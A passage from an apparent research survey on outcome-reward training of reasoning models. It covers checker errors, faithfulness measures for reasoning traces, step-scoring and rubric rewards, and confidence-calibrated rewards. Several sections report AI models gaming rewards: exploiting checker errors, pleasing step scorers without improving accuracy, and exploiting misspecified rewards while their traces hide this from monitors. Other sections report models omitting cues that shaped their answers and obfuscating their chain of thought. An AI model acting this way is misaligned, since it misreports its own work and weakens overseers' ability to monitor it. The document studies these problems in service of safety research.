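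Corrections for GRPO have a similar limitation. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from a correction that estimates the false-negative rate by sending about a tenth of rejected answers to a second model. Zhu and Kang found that such methods did not help when the reference answers were wrong. With 50% of labels wrong, the best of five modified algorithms only matched ordinary GRPO and scored more than three points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean labels. Correcting the references did help on BIRD, where models trained on the corrected set of 600 examples were 5 to 12 points more accurate than those trained on the original set.

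Occasional access to a reliable checker can limit the damage from errors that a model learns to trigger. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth step, stalled models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost. Preventing the collapse required the perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model usually kept the habit that triggered the errors and learned to combine it with correct answers. Because such habits change a checker's error rates, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training.

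## Does the written reasoning still explain the answer?

Even a perfect answer checker can't show whether the model used its trace to reach the answer. A trace is valid if its steps are sound, and the answer depends on the trace if the model would have answered differently without it. Either can be true without the other. Suppose a model has memorised the answer to the cookie problem but still writes out sample A. The trace is valid, but the model would have answered 6 whatever it wrote. If a model writes sample B and gets 6 by adding 4 and 2, its answer may depend entirely on the trace, even though the trace is invalid.

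Whether the written reasoning explains the answer matters to anyone who reads traces to find out where an answer came from or to catch a model misbehaving, but someone who only wants correct answers can ignore it.

An outcome reward measures neither property, but it can favour useful traces indirectly. Suppose half of a model's traces for a problem contain helpful working and reach the correct answer 90% of the time, while the other half reach it 10% of the time. The average GRPO advantage of the helpful traces is then higher by (0.9 − 0.1)/σ, or 1.6, by the same algebra as for sound and unsound traces. If the model could answer correctly 85% of the time without helpful working, the difference would shrink to 0.15. Outcome rewards should therefore favour useful traces on tasks that the model can't solve without writing, and do little to preserve them on other tasks.

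### Measuring dependence and recoverability

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this at Stanford with two measures. Their measure of dependence, Causal Importance of Reasoning, cuts the trace short at every token and makes the model answer at once:

dependence = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T is its probability after all T tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69. If the answer has a probability of 25% for the first nine tenths of the trace and 95% after that, dependence is about 0.26. If its probability is 90% throughout, dependence is 0.

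The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning, tests whether another model can recover the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete every occurrence of the answer from the trace. They have GPT-4o-mini follow the trace to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave almost the same scores.

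Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid. Sample B could score well on both, since anyone who reads "4 + 2" can recover the 6. Low scores still suggest that the trace is a poor guide to the answer.

### Forty tasks

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model already tuned to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Yu and colleagues trained it with GRPO on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of exercises that a program can score, such as geometry problems, ciphers and small sudokus. They limited traces to 1,024 tokens.

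Dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and recoverability on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a dependence score below 0.1. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee better traces, but these results don't show that outcome rewards usually harm them, since each measure held steady or rose on more than half of the tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Recoverability fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

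In geometry, the traces came to include slopes, line equations and the point where two lines meet. On a task that involves rotating, mirroring and cropping a matrix, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague outlines of the required operations. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

To test whether the model needed a trace at all, they trained it again on the same tasks with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version trained to reason was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the version trained to answer immediately. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. These results fit the explanation above.

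Results were good on competition mathematics, which supplies much of the data described in earlier sections. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, dependence from 0.23 to 0.51, and recoverability from 0.23 to 0.42. Model size may also matter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while recoverability generally rose for a 7-billion-parameter model. All of these models are small by current standards, and their traces were short.

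### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues' first remedy was to fine-tune the model on a few good traces before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. The small model learned to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, then went through the same outcome-based training.

| Example traces | Dependence after RLVR | Recoverability after RLVR |
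|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Dependence and recoverability kept rising during reinforcement learning, even though the reward still depended only on the answer. Apparently, training with the outcome reward could build on useful traces once the model wrote some.

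The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the two scores to the reward:

total reward = outcome reward + weight × dependence (or recoverability)

With a weight of 1, the added score rose, the other score generally rose too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise recoverability without reasoning better by copying the question into its trace, since the judge would then no longer need to see the question. Yu and colleagues therefore also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. The extra rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model almost always failed, because they carry no information about how to solve those tasks.

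Other teams have had less success with combined rewards. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that correctness and faithfulness rewards each improved when trained alone, but correctness stagnated when the two were added together. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models to decide when to act and when to abstain. Rewarding them for depending on the trace brought no measurable improvement, even in that dependence. The paper suggests that a model can earn such a reward by learning to need some text before its answer, whatever the text contains.

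Yu and colleagues' dependence score has the same weakness, because it never compares the real trace with filler of the same length. The rise in recoverability is somewhat reassuring, since filler would give the judge no reasoning to follow. Still, I trust the fine-tuning remedy more, because it also improved accuracy and doesn't reward the model for scoring well on a particular measure.

### Does the model mention what influenced it?

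Another way to test a trace is to add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then see whether the trace mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option D. They looked only at cases where the model switched to the suggested option. They used a second model to check whether the trace described the cue as affecting the answer. Merely repeating the cue didn't count.

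DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. The rate depended heavily on the cue.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Best of the non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 2% |
| A black square beside one option, as in the worked examples | 25% | 3% |
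| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% |

Chua and Evans suggest that outcome rewards might encourage such admissions by reinforcing a general habit of mentioning relevant facts. Writing a fact down may help a model weigh it, which could lead to more correct answers. A learned reward model that reads the whole response may discourage the habit. When they used GPT-4o in place of such a model, it preferred the response that hid the cue in 63% to 71% of the pairs where it had a preference, depending on which model wrote the responses. An outcome reward would have scored both responses the same, because their answers were identical.

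This is good evidence that some reasoning models disclose more than ordinary chat models, but weaker evidence that outcome rewards are the cause, because DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in more than their rewards. Models can also learn to disclose by imitation. A Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, up from almost never. Even at 59%, about two in five switched answers came with a trace that didn't acknowledge the reason.

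According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), the 2025 Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that reasoning traces became more informative early in outcome-based training, but the gains didn't continue.

Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in two small reasoning models over 800 steps of GRPO. A separate model read each trace and judged whether a cue had influenced the answer. The score multiplied the share of influenced answers it caught by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared, so 1 is perfect. Training on mathematics alone raised the score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, after which it fell slightly. Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following raised it by 0.15 early on and another 0.09 later. (The early gains are somewhat flattering, since they use the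 best checkpoint from that period.)

Checkpoints with higher scores attended more to the prompt while writing both the trace and the answer, but tended to attend less to the trace while answering. The gains may therefore come from closer attention to the prompt, which could lead a model to mention more cues without relying any more on its reasoning. However, attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, and for one of the two models the scores agreed well with a separate test that altered the end of the trace.

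The average score was also higher after training on easy problems (0.39) than after training on problems the model solved in at most half of its attempts (0.21). Xiong and colleagues suspect that correct answers to hard problems were too rare for the model to learn a consistent way of reasoning. If so, developers who discard easy problems to make training more efficient may also lose some of this benefit.

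### Planting errors and deleting steps

A trace can mention every cue and still have no effect on the answer, so some researchers edit the trace itself. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted a plausible but flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model counted as faithful only if its reasoning and answer agreed, or it explained any change of position, both with and without the insertion. The insertion also had to change either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer.

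Across 12 open models and roughly 7,200 problems, about half of the cases failed. Pass rates were lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%). Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model after different kinds of training.

| Training after pretraining | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
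| RLVR only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then RLVR | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding RLVR after fine-tuning lowered the score by 14 points in one model family and 10 in the other. RLVR alone barely changed MiMo-7B's score, so outcome rewards don't always cause a drop.

The test also penalizes models that correct mistakes. If a model's output points out the planted error and returns to the original conclusion, neither the reasoning nor the answer has changed, and this counts as a failure under the formal definition. RLVR may teach this skill. Self-correction probably doesn't explain most of the failures, however, because Han and colleagues found that the main cause was incoherence after the insertion. In many of these cases, the output dropped the flawed argument without comment, or the reasoning led to one answer and the model gave another.

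The same mismatch appears in models that answer questions about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy but made the trace's conclusion match the final answer less often. Rewarding agreement between the two fixed this. But when the researchers also tried to make the models more robust by training on deliberately misleading captions, training sometimes collapsed and the models relied on shortcuts.

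Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed after 88% of deletions for o4-mini and more than 90% for two DeepSeek-R1 models, but only 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

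That explanation is doubtful. The two DeepSeek-R1 models have 32 and 70 billion parameters, the same sizes as models DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other models on R1's traces. The paper also classifies Grok-4 as lacking such training partly because of how it behaved in the test, which makes the argument circular. A low figure can also mean that a trace states each result more than once. Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of the GSM8K problems right with a trace and 2% without one, so it clearly needed to write something. But deleting a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time, so it may not have needed any particular sentence.

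### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from using different tests. A cue test measures whether the trace discloses that something in the prompt influenced the answer. Cutting the trace short measures whether the answer was settled before the reasoning finished. Planting an error measures how a model behaves when its reasoning starts with a mistake, and a model that recomputes everything will look less dependent on its trace even if it has become more reliable.

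The studies also differ in their starting models and tasks. Chua and Evans compared reasoning models with chat models, whose training may have taught them to leave cues out. The Stanford experiments began with a model that barely used its traces on many tasks, so even after a little fine-tuning, RLVR could still improve this a lot. The fine-tuned models in *RFEval* already passed about 60% of the time, so their pass rate had further to fall. A model also has less need for a trace on a puzzle it can learn to answer directly than on a competition problem.

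On balance, outcome rewards can strengthen the link between trace and answer when the model needs to write out its reasoning to succeed, but they don't keep that link from weakening later. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a paper on models that rate image quality, cites several further studies in which training for reasoning weakened the link. I haven't seen a study that applies all three kinds of test to the same model throughout training. We would learn more from that than from another comparison between finished models.

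### The case for leaving traces unscored

Developers could score traces as well as answers, so that the written reasoning is more likely to explain the answer. The main safety argument against this is that a model may learn to write whatever the scorer rewards while behaving as before. OpenAI researchers made this case in March 2025 in *CoT Monitoring*. If training penalises traces that reveal misbehaviour, the model may keep misbehaving but stop revealing it, and developers may have trouble noticing the change. The paper therefore suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some improvement in behaviour so that traces stay informative.

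Rewarding only the output still puts some pressure on the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model only to produce safe-looking outputs can still lead to traces that hide bad behaviour. The model may extend the habit of looking safe from its outputs to its traces. Also, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces the trace as well. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that heavy use of outcome rewards may remove the incentive to write legibly, because less of the training signal comes from text that people wrote or judged.

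A faulty reward can make reasoning traces uninformative even when the reward doesn't score them. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the models' instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded only responses that exceeded it. Another asked for a correct program but rewarded only programs that passed some tests and failed others. The third asked the model to compare two responses fairly but rewarded it for favouring the one written by Gemini.

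The models learned to do what earned the reward, but the reasoning in their traces was still mostly about the instructions. In the word-limit task, a model could plan to stay within the limit and then write three times as much. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward. Reading traces may therefore fail to reveal the checker errors described in the previous section, even when a model has learned to exploit them.

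These results weaken the case that unscored traces stay honest, but they don't show that direct scoring is safe. The risk depends largely on what the score rewards, since penalising a model for admitting misbehaviour can train it to conceal that misbehaviour. The dependence and recoverability rewards don't penalise any particular content, so they carry less of that risk. But recoverability relies on a second model reading the trace, and the model being trained could learn to tailor its traces to that second model.

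Yan and Hewitt's remedy changes the prompt and leaves the trace unscored. They collect responses that earned different rewards during training and have a language model propose descriptions of what is being rewarded. They test the descriptions by giving them to the untrained model, and keep the one that raises its reward most. They then include this description in the prompt during training. Because the models tend to discuss what is in their prompts, they begin to discuss the real reward in their traces. One trace on the programming task included the words "We need to produce buggy solution".

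This improved the monitoring scores by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and required no prior knowledge of the flaw. But the flaws in these experiments were unusually easy to describe because the reward contradicted the instructions on nearly every example. If a checker were right 99% of the time, far fewer examples would reveal its flaw.

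## Can checking the steps or the stated confidence repair the reward?

The outcome reward can't distinguish sample A in the cookie problem from sample B, or a model that knows an answer from one that guesses it. Developers have tried to supply the missing information by scoring the steps of a trace, or by having the model state its confidence and rewarding it when that confidence is accurate.

### Where step scores come from

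In 2023, Lightman and colleagues paid people to label each reasoning step, producing the dataset PRM800K. Such labels are expensive, and Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of those in PRM800K are wrong.

Another method scores each step without anyone having to read the trace. The model continues the trace several times from each step, as Hwang and colleagues did to find the first pit, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. This score still depends only on final answers. In sample B, almost every continuation from "4 + 2 = 6" would answer 6, so a meaningless step would score close to 1.

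Lucky continuations also blur the difference between good and bad steps. Suppose that after a valid step, a share p of the continuations reason soundly to the end. As before, sound reasoning reaches the reference answer with probability a and unsound reasoning with probability b. If no continuation repairs an invalid step, the expected scores are

after a valid step: pa + (1 − p)b

after an invalid step: b

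A valid step scores p(a − b) higher than an invalid one. On a hard four-option question with p = 0.02, a = 0.95 and b = 0.25, the valid step scores 0.264 and the invalid one 0.25. A developer would need thousands of continuations per step to tell them apart reliably. Continuation scores are therefore least informative on the same questions as answer labels are.

A model that reads the trace can avoid this problem, because it can reject a bad step even if it happens to lead to the right answer. Whether it does so depends on its training. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied two families of open step scorers. Skywork's scorer estimates the chance of success after each step, and the whole trace gets the estimate from the last step. By then the trace contains the answer, so the score is effectively a prediction of whether the answer is right, which makes the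 process reward an outcome reward again. Qwen's scorer looks for the first error, and the whole trace gets the score of its worst step, a rule that could still separate A from B.

### Models learn to please the step scorer

Problems begin when the step score becomes the training reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) multiplied a scorer's step scores into one score per trace and compared it with answer correctness. The two mostly agreed on MATH-500, but on OlympiadBench and the DAPO problems, many traces with correct answers scored low. Some of those low scores may be deserved, since flawed positives are common on hard problems. But when combined step scores replaced the outcome reward in training, the scores rose while correctness stayed flat. According to Gupta and Joshi, the GSM8K accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 71.1% to 31.2%, which a stricter standard of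 reasoning can't explain.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a model of the same size on AIME problems with step scores as the only reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and they attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. (So small a model would probably solve few AIME problems under any reward, so the near-perfect scores are more telling than the low accuracy.)

Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the share of steps before the first detected error. It brought some early gains over the ordinary reward, but progress then stalled. The model had learned to write down only the steps it was very sure of and skip the rest, leaving the unexplained jumps that a step score should discourage. Gupta and Joshi note, drawing on earlier work, that a scorer trained in advance can also become less accurate as the model's writing changes.

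To fix this, Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only when every response in a group has a wrong answer. Ordinary GRPO gives no training signal for such groups, which are common. Before training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct response to 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of DAPO problems. One pass of ordinary GRPO reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

In these groups, the value of a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the trace. If r is the score of a step and S is the number of steps, the value and advantage of step j are

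cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

Aⱼ = (cⱼ − mean of all values in the group) / (standard deviation of all values in the group)

In a group that contains only the wrong samples C and D, the scorer might give C's three steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and D's single step 0.1. C's steps would then have values of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1, and D's would have 0.1. The advantages would be +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90 for C, and −0.90 for D. Training would therefore encourage C's two valid multiplications and discourage its bad division, whereas the outcome reward would provide no training signal.

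Agrawal and colleagues report that this improved average accuracy on six tests by about 20% for the small model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. They also prove that the advantages stay the same if a new writing habit shifts or rescales every value in a group equally. The proof doesn't cover padding a single trace. Because the values are sums, extra steps that score well raise the value of everything before them, so some gaming is still possible.

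This method doesn't address flawed positives. Whenever a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the method uses only the outcome reward, so B still gets the same reward as A.

### A penalty for flawed positives

FAPO, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, keeps the outcome reward and uses a judge to examine only the traces with correct answers. The reward is

- 1 for a correct answer with a sound trace
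- 1 − λ for a correct answer with a flawed trace
- −1 for a wrong answer

The penalty λ is 1 by default, so a flawed positive earns 0. Its effect depends on the rest of the group, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. In a group of eight with four sound correct responses, two flawed positives and two wrong answers, the ordinary rewards are six 1s and two −1s. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so all six correct responses get an advantage of +0.58. With the penalty, the rewards are four 1s, two 0s and two −1s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the flawed positives get an advantage of −0.30.

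The table repeats this calculation for a weaker and a stronger model.

| Responses in the group | Reward | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 1 flawed, 6 wrong | Ordinary | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| | With penalty | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | Ordinary | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| | With penalty | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 6 sound, 2 flawed, 0 wrong | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | none |
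| | With penalty | +0.58 | −1.73 | none |

With λ at 1, the group's mean reward is the share of sound responses minus the share of wrong ones. A flawed positive earns 0, so its advantage is positive when wrong responses outnumber sound ones and negative when the reverse is true. For other values of λ, the advantage turns negative when the ratio of sound to wrong responses exceeds 2/λ − 1. A weak model can therefore still learn from its flawed positives, which Ding and colleagues found useful early in training.

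The penalty matters most in the last group, where every answer is correct. The ordinary reward provides no training signal there, but the penalty still discourages the flawed traces.

### Training the judge

The judge has to check every correct response during training. Qwen3-32B judges well but was too slow to do this. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of flawed positives on a labelled test, but only 69.4% of its flags were right. It often flagged trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction.

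Ding and colleagues therefore trained the small model on verdicts from the large one, keeping a verdict only if three separate readings put the first error at the same step. A judge that answers only yes or no can guess, just as a model solving problems can. So they also rewarded it for finding the error:

judge's reward = ±1 for a right or wrong verdict − (distance from the true error, in steps) / (number of steps in the trace)

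The second term applies only when the judge correctly flags a flawed trace. If the error is at step 4 of 10 and the judge picks step 7, it earns 0.7. After training, the judge caught 91.4% of flawed positives, and 87.5% of its flags were correct, slightly better than its teacher model.

Those figures won't hold throughout training, because the share of flags that are right depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a judge flags 91% of flawed traces and 5% of sound ones. If 30% of the traces that reach correct answers are flawed, 89% of the judge's flags are right, but if only 5% are flawed, that falls to 49%. So as the penalty makes flawed traces rarer, a growing share of the traces it penalizes are sound.

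### What the penalty achieved

The table compares two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with the ordinary reward and the other with the penalty.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalty | Flawed share of correct answers, ordinary | Flawed share, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

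Average accuracy over six tests, including one of programming, rose from 51.0% to 54.8%. These gains are the most convincing evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the traces. Qwen3-32B judged how many correct answers had flawed reasoning, but its verdicts had also trained the judge, so the model may partly have learned to produce reasoning that Qwen3-32B accepts. When Ding and colleagues read 20 correct answers per test themselves, they found flaws in 4, 1 and 10 without the penalty and in 2, 0 and 7 with it, which is also a reduction, though the samples are small.

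The penalty hardly changed the flawed share on GPQA-Diamond. The model had trained only on mathematics, and four-option questions remain easy to answer correctly with bad reasoning.

A stronger penalty may work better than the default. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 without a penalty, 36.8 with the default, and 39.6 when flawed positives began to count against the model as soon as sound responses were half as common as wrong ones. The formula above gives λ = 4/3 for that last setting, although the paper's table prints a different value.

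The judge added less than 20% to the training time. It wrote about 3,000 tokens for each trace, nearly three times the length of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses. Judging takes a smaller share of the time for models that reason at length, because the judge's output hardly grows. With traces of 12,000 tokens, judging took about a tenth of the total time.

### A marking scheme for each problem

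Mang and colleagues gave their scorer a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular problem, whereas a general judge has to work out what a solution needs to contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics to catch the six kinds of flawed positive. A rubric might require the solver to check that a divisor isn't zero, or to prove a pattern after testing a few cases. The criteria had to allow any valid method, and the researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference.

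Gemini then scored sample solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubrics, and Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce its scores. They scaled these scores to between 0 and 1 and used them instead of the outcome reward to train a second Qwen model of the same size with PPO, an older relative of GRPO.

Verified Pass@1024 is the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts has a correct answer and a trace that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, it rose from 26.7% with the outcome reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. The chance of at least one correct answer, regardless of the trace, also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%. The kinds of flaws in the traces changed too.

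| Kind of flaw | Count with outcome reward | Count with rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the outcome | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps, the unexplained jumps to a correct result, fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed traces with more room for mistakes. They argue that the model was not padding its answers to raise its score, because longer responses were slightly less likely to pass Gemini's check (correlation −0.24). This is weak evidence, since hard problems also produce longer responses.

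Verified Pass@1024 is probably too high for both models, because Gemini accepted about 3% of the traces that human annotators judged flawed. If 30 of a model's 1,024 attempts at a problem are flawed positives, and Gemini's mistakes are independent, there is a 60% chance that it accepts at least one. Gemini also wrote the rubrics and scored the training examples, which could have biased its later assessments towards the rubric-trained model. Mang and colleagues compared its assessments with human verdicts and found no such bias.

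The rubric scorer detects flawed positives better than the alternatives tested, but it is far from reliable. Its F1, which is high only if a judge finds most flaws and most of its flags are right, was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model of similar size given a list of common flaws but no rubric, and 0.38 for a general step scorer. Of the traces it scored a perfect 10, 17.6% were still flawed, compared with 98.2% of those it scored 0.

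Writing a rubric takes one call to Gemini per problem, whereas judging every step of ten solutions would take about 200. But the method needs a strong model that can already solve the problem. Mang and colleagues also couldn't separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of learning from Gemini's judgement.

Rubrics can fail in other subjects even when the judge applies them correctly. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment in which a weak judge credited responses for criteria they didn't meet. These mistakes grew from 39% to 65% of the newly credited criteria during training. A strong judge prevented this growth, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts, because the trained model had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out things that mattered.

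### Ranking two correct traces

Step and rubric scores also let a developer form the pair A over B, which answer labels never allow. The developer scores all the samples with correct answers, then chooses a high-scoring one and rejects a low-scoring one. The gap between the two scores should be wide, because a difference of a point or two may be noise.

Gemini's error rates against the human annotators suggest that if a developer randomly paired traces Gemini accepted with traces it flagged, roughly 75% of the pairs would rank a sound trace above a flawed one, and only about 0.5% would do the reverse. In nearly all the remaining pairs, both traces would be sound, and the model would learn whatever else the judge favors, such as extra detail. Even so, these pairs would give a much cleaner signal about reasoning than correct-over-incorrect pairs do on questions that are easy to guess.

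CoME, the system that operates mobile phones, already builds some pairs of this kind, and the Capital One team's selection by step coherence was a similar approach. Mang and colleagues trained with PPO, so their gains don't show how well DPO would work with rubric-ranked pairs. Developers would also need to keep some conventional pairs, since a model can't learn to avoid wrong answers from a set made only of correct ones.

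### Why a 0/1 reward favours guessing

Scoring the steps doesn't help a model that has no good way to answer a question. The honest response is "I don't know," but an outcome reward of 1 or 0 gives it 0 because it doesn't match the reference answer. If p now stands for the chance that the model's best answer is right, giving that answer earns p on average. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever p is above zero. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both rewards, so it preserves this preference.

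If a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining still scores 0, a guess with probability p of being correct scores p − (1 − p) on average, which is higher than abstaining only when p is above one half. The size of the penalty therefore determines how high p must be for answering to be the better choice.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, derive the penalty from the model's record before training. If it originally got a share x₀ of questions right and a share y₀ wrong, a right answer earns y₀, a wrong one costs x₀, and refusing an answerable question earns 0. Answering then pays off when

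p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

For a model that began with 60% right, 30% wrong and 10% refused, the threshold is two thirds. The threshold rises with the model's starting accuracy, so a weaker model can gain by answering at lower confidence.

Gui and colleagues combine this with a check on each step. If a response has a positive advantage, steps that the evidence doesn't support receive only a fraction of it. If the advantage is negative, supported steps receive only a fraction of the penalty. In the cookie problem, this rule would give B's addition little credit and penalize C's first two steps only slightly. The check requires a known set of facts that answer each question, which is available for the reading tasks in their training data but not for most mathematics.

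On three sets of reading questions, FaithRL produced 4.7 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 1.6 points more correct ones than earlier outcome-based methods. The model therefore refused to answer more often without giving fewer correct answers.

### Rewarding an honest estimate

Instead of choosing a threshold, a developer can require the model to answer every question and say how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

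R = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states, from 0 to 1. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

For a fixed p, the expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

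| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A confident guess now gets a negative reward on average, while a guess with an honest confidence estimate gets a small positive one. The reward still gives the model no incentive to refuse, but users can ignore answers whose stated confidence is below a threshold they choose.

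The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model whose stated confidence matches its chance p of being correct scores −p(1 − p) on average. It could therefore get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Some other scoring rules fail even with the correctness term. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, stated with 30% confidence, scores 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer with zero confidence. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

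This reward also provides a training signal in groups where ordinary GRPO has none. If every answer in a group is wrong, the responses that stated less confidence score higher, so the model learns to state less confidence on such problems, though not how to solve them.

The stated confidence refers to the answer, not the reasoning. A model that guesses the right answer on 30% of attempts should learn to state 30%. If it uses an unsound shortcut that works 95% of the time, or recalls a memorised answer, it should learn to state high confidence and will receive nearly the full reward. The Brier term therefore weakens the incentive for lucky guesses but barely reduces the incentive for the more reliable kinds of flawed positive.

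### Effects on accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They trained a separate version on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so 0 is perfect.

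| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tested on HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (tested on mathematics) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
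| Mathematics, correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

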